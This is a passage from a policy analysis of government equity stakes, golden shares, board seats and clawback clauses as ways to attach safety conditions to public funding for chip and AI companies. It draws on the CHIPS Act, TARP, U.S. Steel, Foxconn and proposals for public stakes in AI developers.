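The Intel amendment also shows how officials can make a statutory condition ineffective without repealing it. The CHIPS Act provides for completion dates and for recovering money when a project is late, but it leaves Commerce to set the dates and define completion. Commerce changed the definition of completion for Intel. For another company, it moved the deadlines, including the date after which it could recover money, and that company's projects are now expected to finish two years later than planned. The guardrail on foreign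 expansion is harder to weaken in this way because the Act itself sets its length at ten years from the award.

A statute doesn't guarantee that an agency will act, either. Congress required Commerce to establish a national chip research centre and an industry advisory committee. In August 2025 Commerce cancelled the centre's $7.4 billion award, after the Justice Department advised that the organisation running the centre had been created unlawfully. Commerce then let the committee lapse. GAO found that Commerce had no detailed plan for meeting the law's requirements for either body.

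So the inference seems right, but only for conditions that Congress defines in detail. A law requiring AI developers to complete "appropriate testing" would let the next administration decide that the testing was already complete. Naming the tests, the deadline and the length of the obligation in the law would make the condition much harder to undo in a negotiation. Until Congress passes such a law, a drafter should assume that a future official can trade the safety condition away.

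### The stakes that followed Intel

Commerce has since taken or negotiated stakes in more than 20 other companies. Some have signed final awards, and others had only letters of intent when Commerce or GAO last reported on them.

| Company or group | Funding | Latest reported status | What is public about the stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| USA Rare Earth | $277 million and a $1.3 billion loan | Final award | Size and value |
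| Crucible Metals | $210 million | Final award | That affiliates provided equity |
| Vulcan Elements | $50 million | Final award | Value |
| xLight | $150 million | Final award | That the award includes equity |
| SandboxAQ | $500 million | Final award | Minority and non-controlling |
| I-Pulse | $250 million | Final award | That the award includes equity |
| Nine quantum firms | $2.013 billion | Letters of intent | Minority and non-controlling |
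| Seven AI hardware firms | $874 million | Letters of intent | Minority and non-controlling |
| Four power-chip firms | $389 million | Letters of intent | Minority, non-controlling and non-voting |

xLight is developing a new light source for the machines that print advanced chips. The largest of the quantum awards would be $1 billion for IBM to start a quantum chip foundry in Albany, according to Particle News' *US commits about 2 billion in chips funds to nine quantum firms*. The letters are nonbinding, and the parties were still negotiating the size of the stakes. The July group in NIST's announcement includes up to $245 million for Kepler's AI memory chips and up to $75 million for Extropic, which is building processors that use natural heat fluctuations to solve problems with less energy. The October group will work on power semiconductor devices, modules and materials, according to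 Evertiq's *US to provide up to $389 million in CHIPS awards* (2026).

GlobalFoundries is in both the quantum group and the July group, and could receive a total of $675 million. When the same company negotiates several awards, the agency could attach one security annex to all of them. That would be simpler to check, and a breach could put more money at risk.

A safety condition would make the most sense for the SandboxAQ award. The company uses AI to design new materials for chipmaking, and in June NIST (2026) praised its ability to find new chemicals and molecules. Software that finds useful molecules might also find toxic ones, so Commerce could reasonably ask for outside tests and limits on who may use the system. The public can't tell whether Commerce obtained such rights through its stake, because GAO withheld the details of the equity agreements with xLight, SandboxAQ and I-Pulse as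 proprietary.

Some secrecy about price is reasonable, since a private company may be negotiating with other investors. Secrecy about a safety condition is harder to justify, because other shareholders, customers and staff could report a breach only if they knew what the company had promised. Commerce could publish the safety annex and leave the price out.

In April 2026 Commerce also changed its funding rules so that it can invest in a company without requiring the money to go to a particular research project. Such an award might have no project milestones to which Commerce could attach a safety condition. The condition would then have to cover the whole company, which is better for safety but carries more legal risk.

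### Pay limits and early repayment in the 2008 bank rescue

Tierney quotes another law professor, Brian Quinn, who criticised Commerce for taking ordinary shares in Intel when preferred shares could have protected its investment. Preferred shares usually pay a fixed dividend and rank ahead of ordinary shares if the company fails. Quinn was right about the risk, although ordinary shares have made the government far more money so far. The company can also often buy back preferred shares, which is a disadvantage for safety, as the 2008 bank rescue shows.

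The Treasury bought preferred shares in hundreds of banks under the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP). The banks accepted some limits on executive pay from the start, and in February 2009 Congress made the limits much stricter. At the banks that had received the most money, the top executives and at least the next 20 highest-paid employees could then receive bonuses only in restricted shares worth no more than a third of their total annual pay.

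The same law made it easier for banks to leave the program. Their original contracts had made them wait three years to repay unless they first raised new capital from investors. Congress removed that restriction and let them repay once the Treasury had consulted their regulators. In June 2009 ten large banks repaid about $68 billion, and the pay limits stopped applying to banks that had repaid in full.

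*Escaping TARP* (Wilson and Wu, 2012) found that banks that had paid their chief executives more in 2008 were significantly more likely to repay early, as were larger banks with stronger capital and fewer bad loans. Banks had often cited the pay rules as a reason for leaving. The findings fit that explanation but don't prove it, because a strong bank can afford both a highly paid chief executive and early repayment. Some banks probably also wanted to show investors that they no longer needed help.

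Regulators could have slowed the exits, since they helped decide when a bank was strong enough to repay. TARP's special inspector general reported in 2011 that regulators had instead relaxed their criteria for some of the largest banks after repeated requests from those banks. An AI developer would probably press an agency just as hard to release it from a testing requirement, especially if a competitor didn't face one.

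The pay limits were in a statute, so neither the Treasury nor a bank could negotiate them away. But they lasted only as long as the investment, and they ended first for the banks with the best access to private money. An agency that takes preferred shares in an AI developer should either forbid early repurchase or put the safety condition in a separate agreement, as with a loan.

TARP did have much better oversight than the current stakes. As Roytburg notes, it had a congressional panel, regular GAO audits and a special inspector general who reported to Congress every quarter. Even so, the inspector general complained in 2009 that taxpayers weren't being told what recipients did with the money.

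### The case for owning shares

Equity gives the public a share of the gains. If Commerce had paid the rest of Intel's grant instead, taxpayers would have missed out on tens of billions of dollars in paper profits. They would have kept the right to a share of Intel's project profits, but Commerce never expected much money from that. GAO explains that profit sharing was meant to stop companies from understating their expected profits to win larger grants, so losing it after the grant was set probably cost the government little.

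These profits don't automatically pay for safety work. According to research that Roytburg cites, federal budget rules treat a share purchase as spending and provide very few ways to count the returns. An agency would normally need Congress's approval to spend the gains on hiring AI evaluators.

Supporters can also argue that ownership creates a lasting relationship between the government and a company. A company is likely to listen to one of its largest shareholders, especially one that can also change the laws it works under. Intel warned investors that the government's dual role could discourage other companies from doing deals with it. An official might use the same influence to persuade a developer to delay a risky release. But informal influence depends on who holds office, and outsiders can't check how it is used. The same official could just as easily ask for something unrelated to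 safety, or for an earlier release.

Taking equity also leaves the government with less power to bargain for safety conditions. USA Rare Earth gave Commerce shares worth $277 million in return for $277 million in direct funding, and warrants worth about $302 million for its loan. A company that pays full price for public money has less reason to accept a testing requirement as well. If safety is the government's main aim, it may do better to take fewer shares and ask for stronger conditions.

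An AI developer might also object that government ownership would hurt its sales abroad. Intel earned 76% of its 2024 revenue outside the United States and warned that the stake could expose it to foreign subsidy laws. A grant with a testing requirement might make foreign customers less suspicious than one that makes the US government a part-owner.

### When the owner profits from a risky product

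The earlier example of an AI release can show how much an owner's conflict of interest matters. In that example, a six-month delay cost shareholders 4, and a dangerous system did 40 in damage to the public. A government with a 10% stake therefore gains 0.4 from an immediate release, which equals the expected damage if there is a 1% chance that the system is dangerous. An official who compared only these two amounts would approve the release whenever the risk was below 1%. Without the shares, the official would have no financial reason to accept any risk.

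The government already profits from risky products through taxes, so a small stake probably would not change its overall incentives very much. The federal corporate tax rate is 21%, about twice the share of profits that a 10% stake would give it. But tax revenue comes from every profitable company, and if one developer delays a release, a competitor may earn some of the same money and pay tax on it. A stake ties the government's gain to one company. It also gives the department that made the investment a visible success to protect.

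Some evidence suggests that governments regulate what they own less strictly. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (2016), by David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro, found that publicly owned facilities in the US were more likely than private ones to violate clean air and drinking water laws and less likely to face penalties. Those facilities belonged entirely to public bodies, many of them local, so the effect of a 10% federal stake could be much smaller. The finding is still reason to worry about Commerce's double role as shareholder and tester.

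Making the stake passive doesn't solve this problem, because a non-voting share rises in value just as much as a voting one when a product sells well. The October stakes would therefore leave Commerce with an owner's financial interest but no vote, which is close to the worst combination for safety.

A better arrangement would move the shares to a department that neither tests nor regulates AI, and let an independent evaluator decide whether the company has met its safety condition. The warrant described earlier would also help, because the government would gain financially from enforcing the condition. But it could then profit from claiming breaches that hadn't happened, so the evaluator, not the department that owns the warrant, should decide when the government can use it.

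## Board seats, golden shares and other vetoes

A government that wants a say in a company's decisions, and not just a share of its profits, has to negotiate for that separately. It can ask for a seat on the board, an observer at board meetings, or a right to veto certain decisions. None of these requires a large stake. The Chinese state has a director at one of ByteDance's main companies although it owns only 1% of the shares, while the US government owns about 10% of Intel and has no director there.

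### What each right allows

| Right | What the holder can do | Can the holder stop a model release? |
|---|---|---|
| Observer seat | Attend board meetings and read the papers, without a vote | No |
| Board seat | Vote on board decisions and inspect company records | Only if enough other directors agree |
| Consent right | Refuse permission for certain decisions under a contract | Yes, if the contract covers releases |
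| Golden share | Refuse permission for certain decisions under the company's charter | Yes, if the charter covers releases |

A board observer, like the one the Department of Energy has at Lithium Americas' joint venture, may hear about a failed test early enough for the agency to act. But companies usually reserve the right to exclude observers while the board talks to its lawyers, which it will want to do when a safety failure could lead to lawsuits. The agreement should therefore require the company to give the observer all evaluation results and incident reports, even if the observer has to leave the room.

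A consent right is a company's promise not to make certain decisions without the holder's permission. Since 2024 Delaware law has expressly allowed a company to make this promise to a shareholder by contract. A golden share puts the promise in the charter, the company's basic legal document, which the board can't change alone. A court can treat a decision that breaks the charter as invalid, whereas a company that breaks a contract may only have to pay damages. Neither remedy helps much once a model's weights are on the internet, so the holder also needs the right to ask a court to stop a release in advance.

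### A director's duty to the company

Under Delaware law, directors owe duties of care and loyalty to the company and its shareholders as a whole, whoever appointed them, so a director chosen by the government can't simply vote as an agency instructs. Courts give directors wide discretion, and this director could vote to delay a dangerous model on the grounds that an accident would bring lawsuits and drive away customers. It would be harder to justify a delay that protected the public from harm nobody could trace to the company.

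The director would have more freedom at a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must also weigh the interests of people it affects. OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations. In October 2025, OpenAI went further and committed to Delaware's attorney general that its directors would consider only the company's mission when deciding safety and security questions. A public funder could ask other developers for the same term in a funding agreement, which would change the duties of the whole board rather than add one sympathetic member.

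A director can inspect far more of a company's records than an ordinary shareholder can, including test results that never reached the board. But directors must keep what they learn confidential. Delaware courts have sometimes let directors share information with the investor that appointed them, though a company can restrict this by agreement. The funding agreement should therefore allow the director to send evaluation results and incident reports to the agency. The director should come from outside the government, because federal ethics law generally bars officials from working on matters that affect a company whose board they sit on. An AI expert at the Commerce Department who joined a developer's board might have to stop working on that developer's models.

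One vote is also unlikely to stop a release. On a board of nine, the government's director would need four others to agree to a delay. The board may not even vote on the release, because boards usually leave product decisions to managers. The charter can require board approval for each release, or give one director extra votes on safety questions, but the government's director would still owe a duty to the company.

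A consent right suits a safety condition better than a board seat does. A shareholder that does not control a company can generally use its rights in its own interest, so a government with a consent right could block a model's release solely because the model would endanger the public.

### The golden share in U.S. Steel

Golden shares are generally rare in the United States (Holland & Knight, 2025), but in 2025 the Trump administration obtained one in U.S. Steel without paying for it. Nippon Steel needed federal clearance to buy the company, and agreed to the golden share as part of a national security agreement. Nippon could not get that clearance anywhere else, which gave the government more leverage than an agency has when it offers money to a company that can borrow elsewhere.

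The agreement contains ten limits on the company, covering production, pay and operations, according to Argus Media's *Nippon adopts terms for US Steel purchase* (2025). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick listed the main ones in The Nation (Thailand)'s *"Golden Share" to help US Steel keep its name, Lutnick says* (2025). Without consent, the company can't:

- change its name or move its headquarters from Pittsburgh;
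- reduce, waive or delay Nippon's promised $14 billion investment;
- transfer production or jobs outside the United States;
- close or idle plants before certain dates.

It also needs consent to relocate the company abroad. This term is worth copying, because a company might otherwise escape a golden share by moving to a country whose law doesn't recognise it. The government can also appoint and remove one independent director.

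While Donald Trump is president, U.S. Steel's charter requires the company to get written consent from "Donald J. Trump or President Trump's Designee", according to Spotlight PA (2025). At any other time, the company needs the consent of the Treasury and Commerce departments. This wording does not support the White House's statement that the veto belongs to whoever is president. Trump delegated the veto to William Kimmitt, the Commerce Department's under secretary for international trade, in *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation* (2025).

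The administration had already used the golden share by then. In September 2025, U.S. Steel planned to stop processing steel slabs at its Granite City plant in Illinois, but said it would not lay off the workers. The Wall Street Journal reported that Lutnick called the chief executive and said the president would block this. The company then dropped the plan.

This shows that a veto can work quickly, and without anyone formally using it. But the charter lists which decisions need consent without giving grounds for refusing it, so an official could block a sensible closure because an election was coming. The terms of a safety veto should specify both the decisions that need consent and the grounds for refusing it.

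### Golden shares in Japan, Britain and China

Japan's golden share in Rapidus is a closer precedent for a funding deal because it came with public money. The government helped set up the company in 2022 to make advanced chips, and later agreed to invest ¥100 billion in return for shares. The golden share lets the government block important decisions, mainly to stop the company's shares or technology from going to foreign buyers against the national interest. Japanese press reports said the government would start with only about a tenth of the votes and could get many more if Rapidus ran into serious trouble. An AI funding agreement could likewise give the government more votes after a failed safety test, which would apply the incomplete-contract theory described earlier.

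Britain has held special shares in the defence companies BAE Systems and Rolls-Royce since it privatised them in the 1980s. They have a face value of £1 and protect a short list of rules. No foreign investor may control more than 15% of the votes at either company, and most of BAE's directors must be British. Rolls-Royce needs the government's consent to sell its nuclear business. The shares give ministers no general say over what the companies make. This is probably one reason private investors have tolerated them for about 40 years.

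The European Court of Justice has been suspicious of broader vetoes. In 2003 it ruled against Britain's special share in the airport operator BAA because the share restricted the free movement of capital. In 2002 it had upheld Belgium's golden shares in two gas companies. The Belgian minister could oppose only certain decisions, had to act within a strict time limit and give reasons, and could be challenged in court. An EU government that wants a veto over AI releases should start from the Belgian terms. They are also a good model for countries outside the EU because they protect a company from arbitrary decisions.

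Chinese state bodies have bought stakes of about 1% in the local subsidiaries of several internet companies. In 2020 a state-backed investor paid roughly $1.5 million for 1% of a Weibo subsidiary and the right to appoint a director. In 2021 another took 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese company and one of its three board seats. The Financial Times reported in 2023 that the director in that seat had a say over business strategy and could choose the group's chief censor. ByteDance has said the stake does not affect TikTok or its other businesses abroad.

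It is hard to tell how much control the Chinese stakes add, because regulators could already order the companies to remove content. But the stakes show that the terms of a share matter more than its size, and how a government could misuse a veto over AI. An official who can stop a chatbot from giving instructions for making a weapon might also want to stop it from criticising the president, so a safety veto should explicitly rule out that use.

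### Why Pure Lithium refused a 51% stake

The Commerce Department asked for far more than a veto in talks with Pure Lithium, a private company that has developed a lithium metal battery. *Exclusive-Lutnick asked battery startup Pure Lithium to accept US takeover* (Scheyder, 2026) describes the talks, based on company documents and a person with direct knowledge of them. At a meeting on 29 July 2026, Lutnick asked for 51% of the company, saying the government needed control so that the military and other agencies could use the battery.

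In return, the government would set aside $1 billion for a factory, from money that Japan had pledged to invest in the United States. An investment vehicle controlled by the two governments would own the factory. Pure Lithium would run it under contract and get part of the revenue left after debt payments, but none of the $1 billion. Lutnick also suggested that the takeover could help Pure Lithium in its lawsuit against Panasonic, which it accuses of copying its technology.

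Pure Lithium refused. Its lawyers wrote that a 51% stake was "far outside precedent and invites scrutiny" and that the arrangement would "cripple" its ability to raise capital or sell shares to the public. They also objected that the company would not control the factory. Pure Lithium offered 9.9% instead, and the Commerce Department rejected that offer in August. The largest stake the administration had agreed to take in any company was 15%, in MP Materials, according to Scheyder.

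The company's objections seem reasonable, and the government could have met its stated aim with much less. A purchase contract could have given the military priority for new batteries, and a consent right could have stopped a sale to a foreign buyer. Someone who wants an AI developer to accept outside testing should likewise ask only for a right over testing and release. A developer might accept that even if it would refuse to sell half of itself.

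It was also easier for Pure Lithium to refuse than for Nippon or Intel. In *The Battery Startup That Turned Down Secretary Lutnick's Federal Takeover Attempt* (DeHaven, 2026), the Cato Institute points out that refusing is harder when the government holds a permit the company needs or money it has already promised. Nippon needed a permit, and Intel had been promised money.

### OpenAI's offer of 5%

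On 2 July 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the US government a 5% stake. The stake would have been worth about $42.6 billion at the company's $852 billion valuation, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wanted other leading US developers to also give 5% to a fund modelled on Alaska's, which pays residents a yearly dividend from oil revenue. OpenAI would donate its shares, according to The Next Web (2026).

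The Reuters account of Sam Altman's proposal to give the US government 5% of OpenAI, carried by CTV News, mentions no board seat or veto. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Sam Altman Floats Plan to Give US Govt 5% OpenAI Stake* says the proposal "stops well short of government control". Even ordinary voting shares would give the government little say at OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, a nonprofit foundation appoints all the company's directors and can replace them at any time. When OpenAI set up this structure in October 2025, the foundation owned 26% of the company, slightly less than Microsoft's 27%. The foundation's control comes from special voting rights that only it holds.

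OpenAI's structure also includes something close to a private safety veto. Under commitments to Delaware's attorney general, the foundation's safety and security committee can halt a model's release. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, attends the company's board meetings as a nonvoting observer, which gives him access to information without making him responsible for the company's profits. But the foundation's large stake loses value if a delay hurts the company, and most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. A government could make this check more independent by requiring the committee to send each decision, with the test results behind it, to an outside agency.

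Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) pointed out that if the government owned part of OpenAI, a conflict of interest would affect its decisions about the company's releases. The government already had a good deal of power over releases without owning any shares. OpenAI had just delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the administration's request, and Lutnick had reportedly warned Altman not to release it without approval. Anthropic disabled two of its models worldwide for most of June because of export controls, which the government lifted at the end of the month. But the government had no agreed test, so developers could not know in advance which models would be acceptable.

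Investors told Axios that the offer looked like a publicity stunt or an attempt to win favour with the administration. There was some reason to expect favours. Patterson and Mallaby cite a New York Times report that after the government bought into Intel, Lutnick called other technology executives to ask them to consider Intel when they needed chips. Mallaby says these included Elon Musk and Tim Cook. But 5% for every American household is a meaningful offer if AI companies take a growing share of the economy's income. The offer dealt with who gets the money and left safety to other arrangements.

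Talks on the offer were at an early stage in July, and a deal might have needed an act of Congress. Anthropic had not discussed a stake with the White House, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026). By early December, neither OpenAI nor the government had announced an agreement.

### Senator Sanders's bill for a 50% stake

Senator Bernie Sanders wants the government to have real voting power. His *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, introduced in the U.S. Senate on 18 June 2026, would make a company with 100 shares issue 100 new ones and give them to a public fund, which would then own half the company. This tax, paid in shares, would apply to companies with more than $200 million a year in revenue from AI data centres, AI chips, advanced robotics or models trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations. The computing threshold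 is a tenth of the one in the state safety laws.

A seven-member commission would cast the fund's votes and choose as many directors as its shares allowed. The president would nominate the commissioners from lists provided by congressional leaders, and the Senate would confirm them. No more than four could belong to the same party. They could not own shares in the companies, have worked for one in the previous two years, or take a job with one for five years afterwards.

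According to a summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, one seat would go to someone with "AI safety expertise". The bill itself only requires experience in the "development, deployment, or governance" of AI systems, so a former sales executive at a developer might qualify. A drafter who wants a safety expert should define the expertise, for example as five years of work testing advanced models for dangerous capabilities.

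The bill would also give the fund's board representatives a duty to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even if that hurt other shareholders. Nobody could sue them for doing so. This would remove the main legal problem with an ordinary government board seat. But the bill doesn't rank the five goals or require any model tests, so two representatives could reach opposite conclusions about the same release.

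Sanders argues that the public needs "the ability to stand up and say no" to harmful developments (Roll Call, *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*). His office says a handful of billionaires should not decide the future of AI behind closed doors (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). His bill has two advantages over a funding condition. It would cover developers that don't need public money, and its directors could respond to dangers that nobody had anticipated in a contract.

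Critics think the power would do more harm than good. The American Action Forum, a free-market think tank, argues in *An End to AI Competition?* that companies would compete for political favour rather than customers, and that other directors might vote with the government's representatives out of fear. It also argues that having one owner with the same goals at every major developer would weaken competition. Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*, reports that David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, called the idea nationalisation and warned of a Chinese-style social credit system.

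The worry about political favour is the strongest of these, given how the administration has treated Intel and U.S. Steel. The Forum overstates the law when it says common ownership of competitors is generally illegal, since index funds own shares in competing companies. US antitrust law restricts people from serving as directors of two competitors, which is a better reason to worry about the fund's representatives.

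The bill might not even give the public a reliable way to stop a release, because it doesn't specify whether releases need the board's approval. Suppose the fund chose five of a developer's ten directors and all five wanted to delay a model. If the release needed board approval, those five could block it, because a tied motion fails. If managers could release the model without a vote, the five would need a sixth vote to stop them.

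Another clause could hinder coordinated caution because it bars the commission from using its votes to coordinate the competitive conduct of rival companies. If OpenAI and Anthropic had models with the same dangerous flaw, each might want to wait only if the other did too, but a commission plan to delay both models could break this rule. An exception for safety tests that apply equally to all developers would solve the problem.

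A half-owner also has a larger financial interest in an early release. In the earlier example, a government with 10% of the shares gained from an immediate release if the risk was below 1%. With 50%, that limit rises to 5%. The commission's duty to promote public safety should push it against an early release, but the public would also expect the fund to pay each person $1,000 a year.

The bill lets the president remove commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, which is meant to protect them from political pressure. That protection may not last, because the Supreme Court has limited Congress's power to shield officials from removal. If the president could dismiss commissioners at will, he would indirectly control half the votes at every major US developer.

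The bill had no cosponsors when Sanders introduced it, according to *'Make AI work for ordinary people'* (Munis, 2026). Altman told Sanders that he supported public ownership but not a 50% stake. Trump had also said he liked the idea of a public stake, but the White House had not specified its size or how the government would use it. According to Roll Call, the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. It had not become law by early December 2026 and will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

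### A narrow veto over release

An agency that wants to stop dangerous releases could ask for much less than Sanders does. The following clause gives a public official, the Safety Holder, a say only when a model has not passed an agreed test:

> Neither the Company nor an Affiliate shall release a Covered Model without the Safety Holder's written consent, unless an Approved Evaluator certifies that the same version passed every test in Annex A. The Evaluator shall report within 20 working days of receiving full access to the model. If it is late through no fault of the Company, a second Approved Evaluator shall report within 10 more working days. If the model fails, the Company may fix it and repeat the tests, or ask for consent. The Safety Holder shall answer within 10 working days and publish its reasons, which may concern only the dangers in Annex A. Failure to answer in time counts as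 refusal. The Company may appeal a refusal to the Review Panel, which shall decide within 10 working days. The Safety Holder shall not refuse consent because of opinions the model expresses, or ask for anything in return for consent. Neither a certificate nor a consent is a defence to a claim for harm the model causes.

The company should put this clause in its charter as the terms of a golden share, so that the clause still applies after the company has repaid a loan or spent a grant. The charter should also require the Safety Holder's consent to any merger, move or amendment that would remove the clause. If the parent company controls the models, the parent has to issue the share.

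The earlier sample clause on evaluation bans the release of a model that fails, but this one allows exceptions. If a model failed because it was too good at finding flaws in software, for example, the Safety Holder could let the developer give it to a few hospitals and banks so they could fix their own systems before anyone else can use the model.

A model that passes evaluation waits 20 working days, or 30 if the first evaluator is late. For comparison, Lichtenberg reports that the executive order of June 2026 asks developers to submit advanced models voluntarily for a 30-day review. A model that fails could wait about ten weeks if the evaluator is late and the company loses every round. That is a long time in this industry, but the company can shorten the wait by fixing the model. Annex A should exempt urgent security patches that add no new capabilities, because the clause could otherwise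 force a developer to leave a known flaw open for a month.

The delays would be much worse if other governments wanted the same power. A Forrester analyst quoted by CTV News expected them to demand similar stakes if the United States took one. Governments could reduce these delays by accepting each other's evaluators.

The official needs technical knowledge to decide whether to allow an exception, even though the evaluator decides whether a model passed. Kimmitt's background in trade may suit a veto over steel plants, but it would be little help with a test for biological weapons. The Safety Holder should have its own technical staff and belong to a body that owns no shares in AI companies.

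The evaluator can also miss a danger that Annex A doesn't mention. If someone discovered one the day before a release, this clause wouldn't let the government stop the release. The government would have to rely on other laws, as it did when it used export controls against Anthropic's models. A broader veto would cover unlisted dangers, but few developers would agree to one.

**Liability.** Directors who obey the charter should be safe from shareholder suits over a delay. Without paragraph 6, a developer could argue after an accident that the government had approved the model. The government would probably be hard to sue, since federal law generally protects it from damages for its officials' policy judgments. A veto holder shouldn't owe other investors the duties of a controlling shareholder, because since 2025 Delaware law has generally treated a minority shareholder as controlling only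 if it has at least a third of the votes.

A wrongful refusal is harder to deal with. If a release would earn $100 million a week, a mistaken refusal that lasted four weeks would cost the developer $400 million. If the agency had to compensate the developer, officials might never refuse a release, but without compensation the developer would bear the whole loss. A reasonable compromise is to offer a fast appeal and award damages only if the official acted in bad faith.

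An official could abuse the veto by threatening to block a release unless the developer hired a friend or changed what its chatbot said about the president. Paragraph 5 forbids both, and a developer whose model has passed evaluation doesn't need the official's consent. The evaluator is therefore the obvious target for pressure, so the Safety Holder should have no power to choose, pay or dismiss evaluators. A ban on judging the model's opinions should also reduce, but not remove, the First Amendment risk described earlier.

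The clause can't prevent a phone call like the one Lutnick made to U.S. Steel. A government that can impose export controls or withhold a contract can still pressure a developer whose model has passed every test. But the developer would at least have the evaluator's certificate to show to a court, its shareholders and the press.

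## Detecting breaches, recovering money and resisting waivers

A safety condition is worth little unless officials notice when the recipient breaks it and then act. A drafter should plan for officials who do neither, and for a later government that no longer wants the condition.

### From a missed report to a remedy

Suppose an agency agrees to pay a developer a $200 million grant in four equal instalments. The agreement requires an outside evaluator's report 30 days before the release of any new model. After receiving two instalments, the developer releases a model without a report.

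The agency first has to notice the breach. The public can see a release but not that the required report is missing, and the official who should have received the report may have left or may be handling twenty other awards. The Department of Energy took four months to notice Fisker's missed target. Sometimes the agency stops asking for reports. GAO found that Commerce no longer requires Intel to report progress on its original milestones. If the agency published the date on which it received each evaluator's report, anyone could compare it with the release date.

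An audit should catch what the firm leaves out of its reports, but it can fail if the agency accepts the firm's own figures. In 2019 New Jersey's comptroller examined a sample of subsidised projects and could not confirm nearly 3,000 of the jobs that companies had reported. Wisconsin had a better system for its subsidy to the electronics maker Foxconn. State law required auditors to check every year for five years how the state's development agency verified Foxconn's claims, according to an audit summary from the Wisconsin Legislature. In one review, the auditors told the agency to change its written procedures. Auditing the agency as well as the firm is worth copying, because careless checks by the agency can do as much harm as dishonesty by the firm. Outsiders should worry if the audits appear late or cover less each year.

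Someone then has to decide that the facts amount to a breach. CHIPS awards set three dates for this. A company that misses the "anticipated completion date" for a milestone loses nothing. If it misses the later "due date", it loses the payment for that milestone. If it misses the "clawback date" for the whole project, Commerce may demand back what it has already paid. By April 2026, eleven companies had completed 24 milestones, all by the due date but only about half by the anticipated date. An agency can avoid finding a breach by allowing plenty of time before the due and clawback dates or by moving them. A safety deadline tied to a model's release is harder to move, but a developer may call its release a "preview" and hope the agency agrees. Outsiders can spot this if they can read the definition of release and see that customers are already using the model.

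Next, the agency should send a written notice, which starts the period for fixing the breach. Officials may prefer a phone call, especially if they talk to the firm every week. But if they only call, the period never starts, and the firm may later argue that the agency accepted its conduct. A public list of notices would let outsiders see whether the agency had sent one.

The developer will probably offer to run the tests late, and the agency may sensibly agree. But the talks risk spreading to other subjects. The agency may want the firm to hire more people or build a second site, and a safety term is easy to give up in return because nobody has been hurt yet. Outsiders normally learn of the trade only from the amended agreement, if they see it at all.

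Finally, the agency can withhold the third instalment of $50 million and demand back the $100 million it has already paid. Withholding the instalment requires no action from officials, but recovering the $100 million requires a formal demand, possibly a lawsuit, and a firm that still has the money. If the third payment appears in the federal spending database and the agency still has no evaluator's report, the agency has in effect waived the condition.

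### Money recovered and money never paid

Politicians tend to describe withheld money and recovered money in the same way, which makes clawbacks look more effective than they are.

| Case | Amount announced | Never paid | Recovered after payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foxconn in Wisconsin, 2021 | $2.77 billion | All of it | None |
| Natcast, 2025 | $7.4 billion | Probably most of it | Most of what Commerce had paid |
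| General Motors in Ohio, 2020 | $28 million | None | $28 million |

Only General Motors had to return money because it broke a promise.

In 2017 Wisconsin offered Foxconn up to $2.85 billion in tax credits for a $10 billion display factory and 13,000 jobs. The company scaled back the factory and employed only 281 people in the state in 2019, according to ENR. The state's development agency refused to pay any credits because Foxconn had hired too few people, PBS Wisconsin reported. The state had no credits to recover because the original contract paid only after the company had met its hiring targets.

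In April 2021 Wisconsin and Foxconn agreed on a much smaller deal. The State of Wisconsin's *Gov. Evers Announces Renegotiated Foxconn Contract to Save Taxpayers $2.77 Billion* (2021) described the difference as a saving, though the state had never paid the money. Foxconn could now earn up to $80 million if it hired nearly 1,500 people and invested more than $650 million, according to WUWM (2021). That comes to about $55,000 per job, compared with $219,000 in the first contract.

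The new contract also made it easier to qualify for credits. Foxconn had to reach only 80% of its job target each year, which meant 481 employees by the end of 2020. It had 579 eligible jobs and received nearly $30 million in credits, its first from the state, according to WPR. About nine-tenths of that sum was for investment rather than jobs.

Critics thought the state had given in. Farren, an economist, told WPR that Wisconsin would have owed nothing under the first contract and was "throwing good money after bad". He was right as long as Foxconn kept missing its targets. But under the first contract, the state could have faced a much larger bill if the company had grown later, and perhaps a lawsuit over the refused credits. Paying up to $80 million to remove that risk was defensible. The worrying part for safety conditions is that the parties fixed the problem by lowering the target to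 something the company could meet. A developer that kept failing its safety tests might ask for the same.

Natcast was a nonprofit that the Biden administration helped create to run the national chip research centre. On 25 August 2025, Lutnick (2025) wrote to its chief executive that Natcast's $7.4 billion agreement had never been legally valid. *Trump Administration Overhauls CHIPS R&D Plans* (Zhang, 2025) reports that he publicly described this as "clawing back" the money. Most of it had probably never left the Treasury, because the main agreement was only seven months old and provided for payments over ten years. GAO found that Commerce recovered most of what it had paid, but does not give the amount. Another $64.1 million had already gone to third parties for costs such as leases.

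Lutnick also called Natcast a "slush fund" that enriched Biden loyalists, Zhang reports, but his legal argument relied on a law that stops agencies from creating corporations to act for them without specific permission from Congress, not on misused money or a missed milestone. The case therefore provides little evidence that Commerce can recover money from a recipient that breaks its terms. Every CHIPS factory milestone completed by April 2026 was on time, so the clawback dates in those agreements had not yet had a real test.

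State and European records provide some evidence that governments recover money. Ohio had given General Motors about $60 million in tax credits to keep its Lordstown car plant open. When the company closed the plant in 2019, the state's attorney general wanted all the money back. Ohio settled for $28 million and the company's promise to spend another $12 million in the area. No reliable national count of such recoveries seems to exist, because states report them in different ways or not at all.

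European Union recoveries can be much larger, but they usually concern aid that governments should never have granted. In 2016 the European Commission ordered Ireland to collect €13 billion in unpaid tax from Apple. Ireland did not want the money and appealed. Apple paid €14.3 billion, including interest, into a holding account in 2018, and the courts settled the matter in 2024. The case shows that an outside authority can make a reluctant government recover a subsidy, although the process took eight years.

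### Why officials hold back

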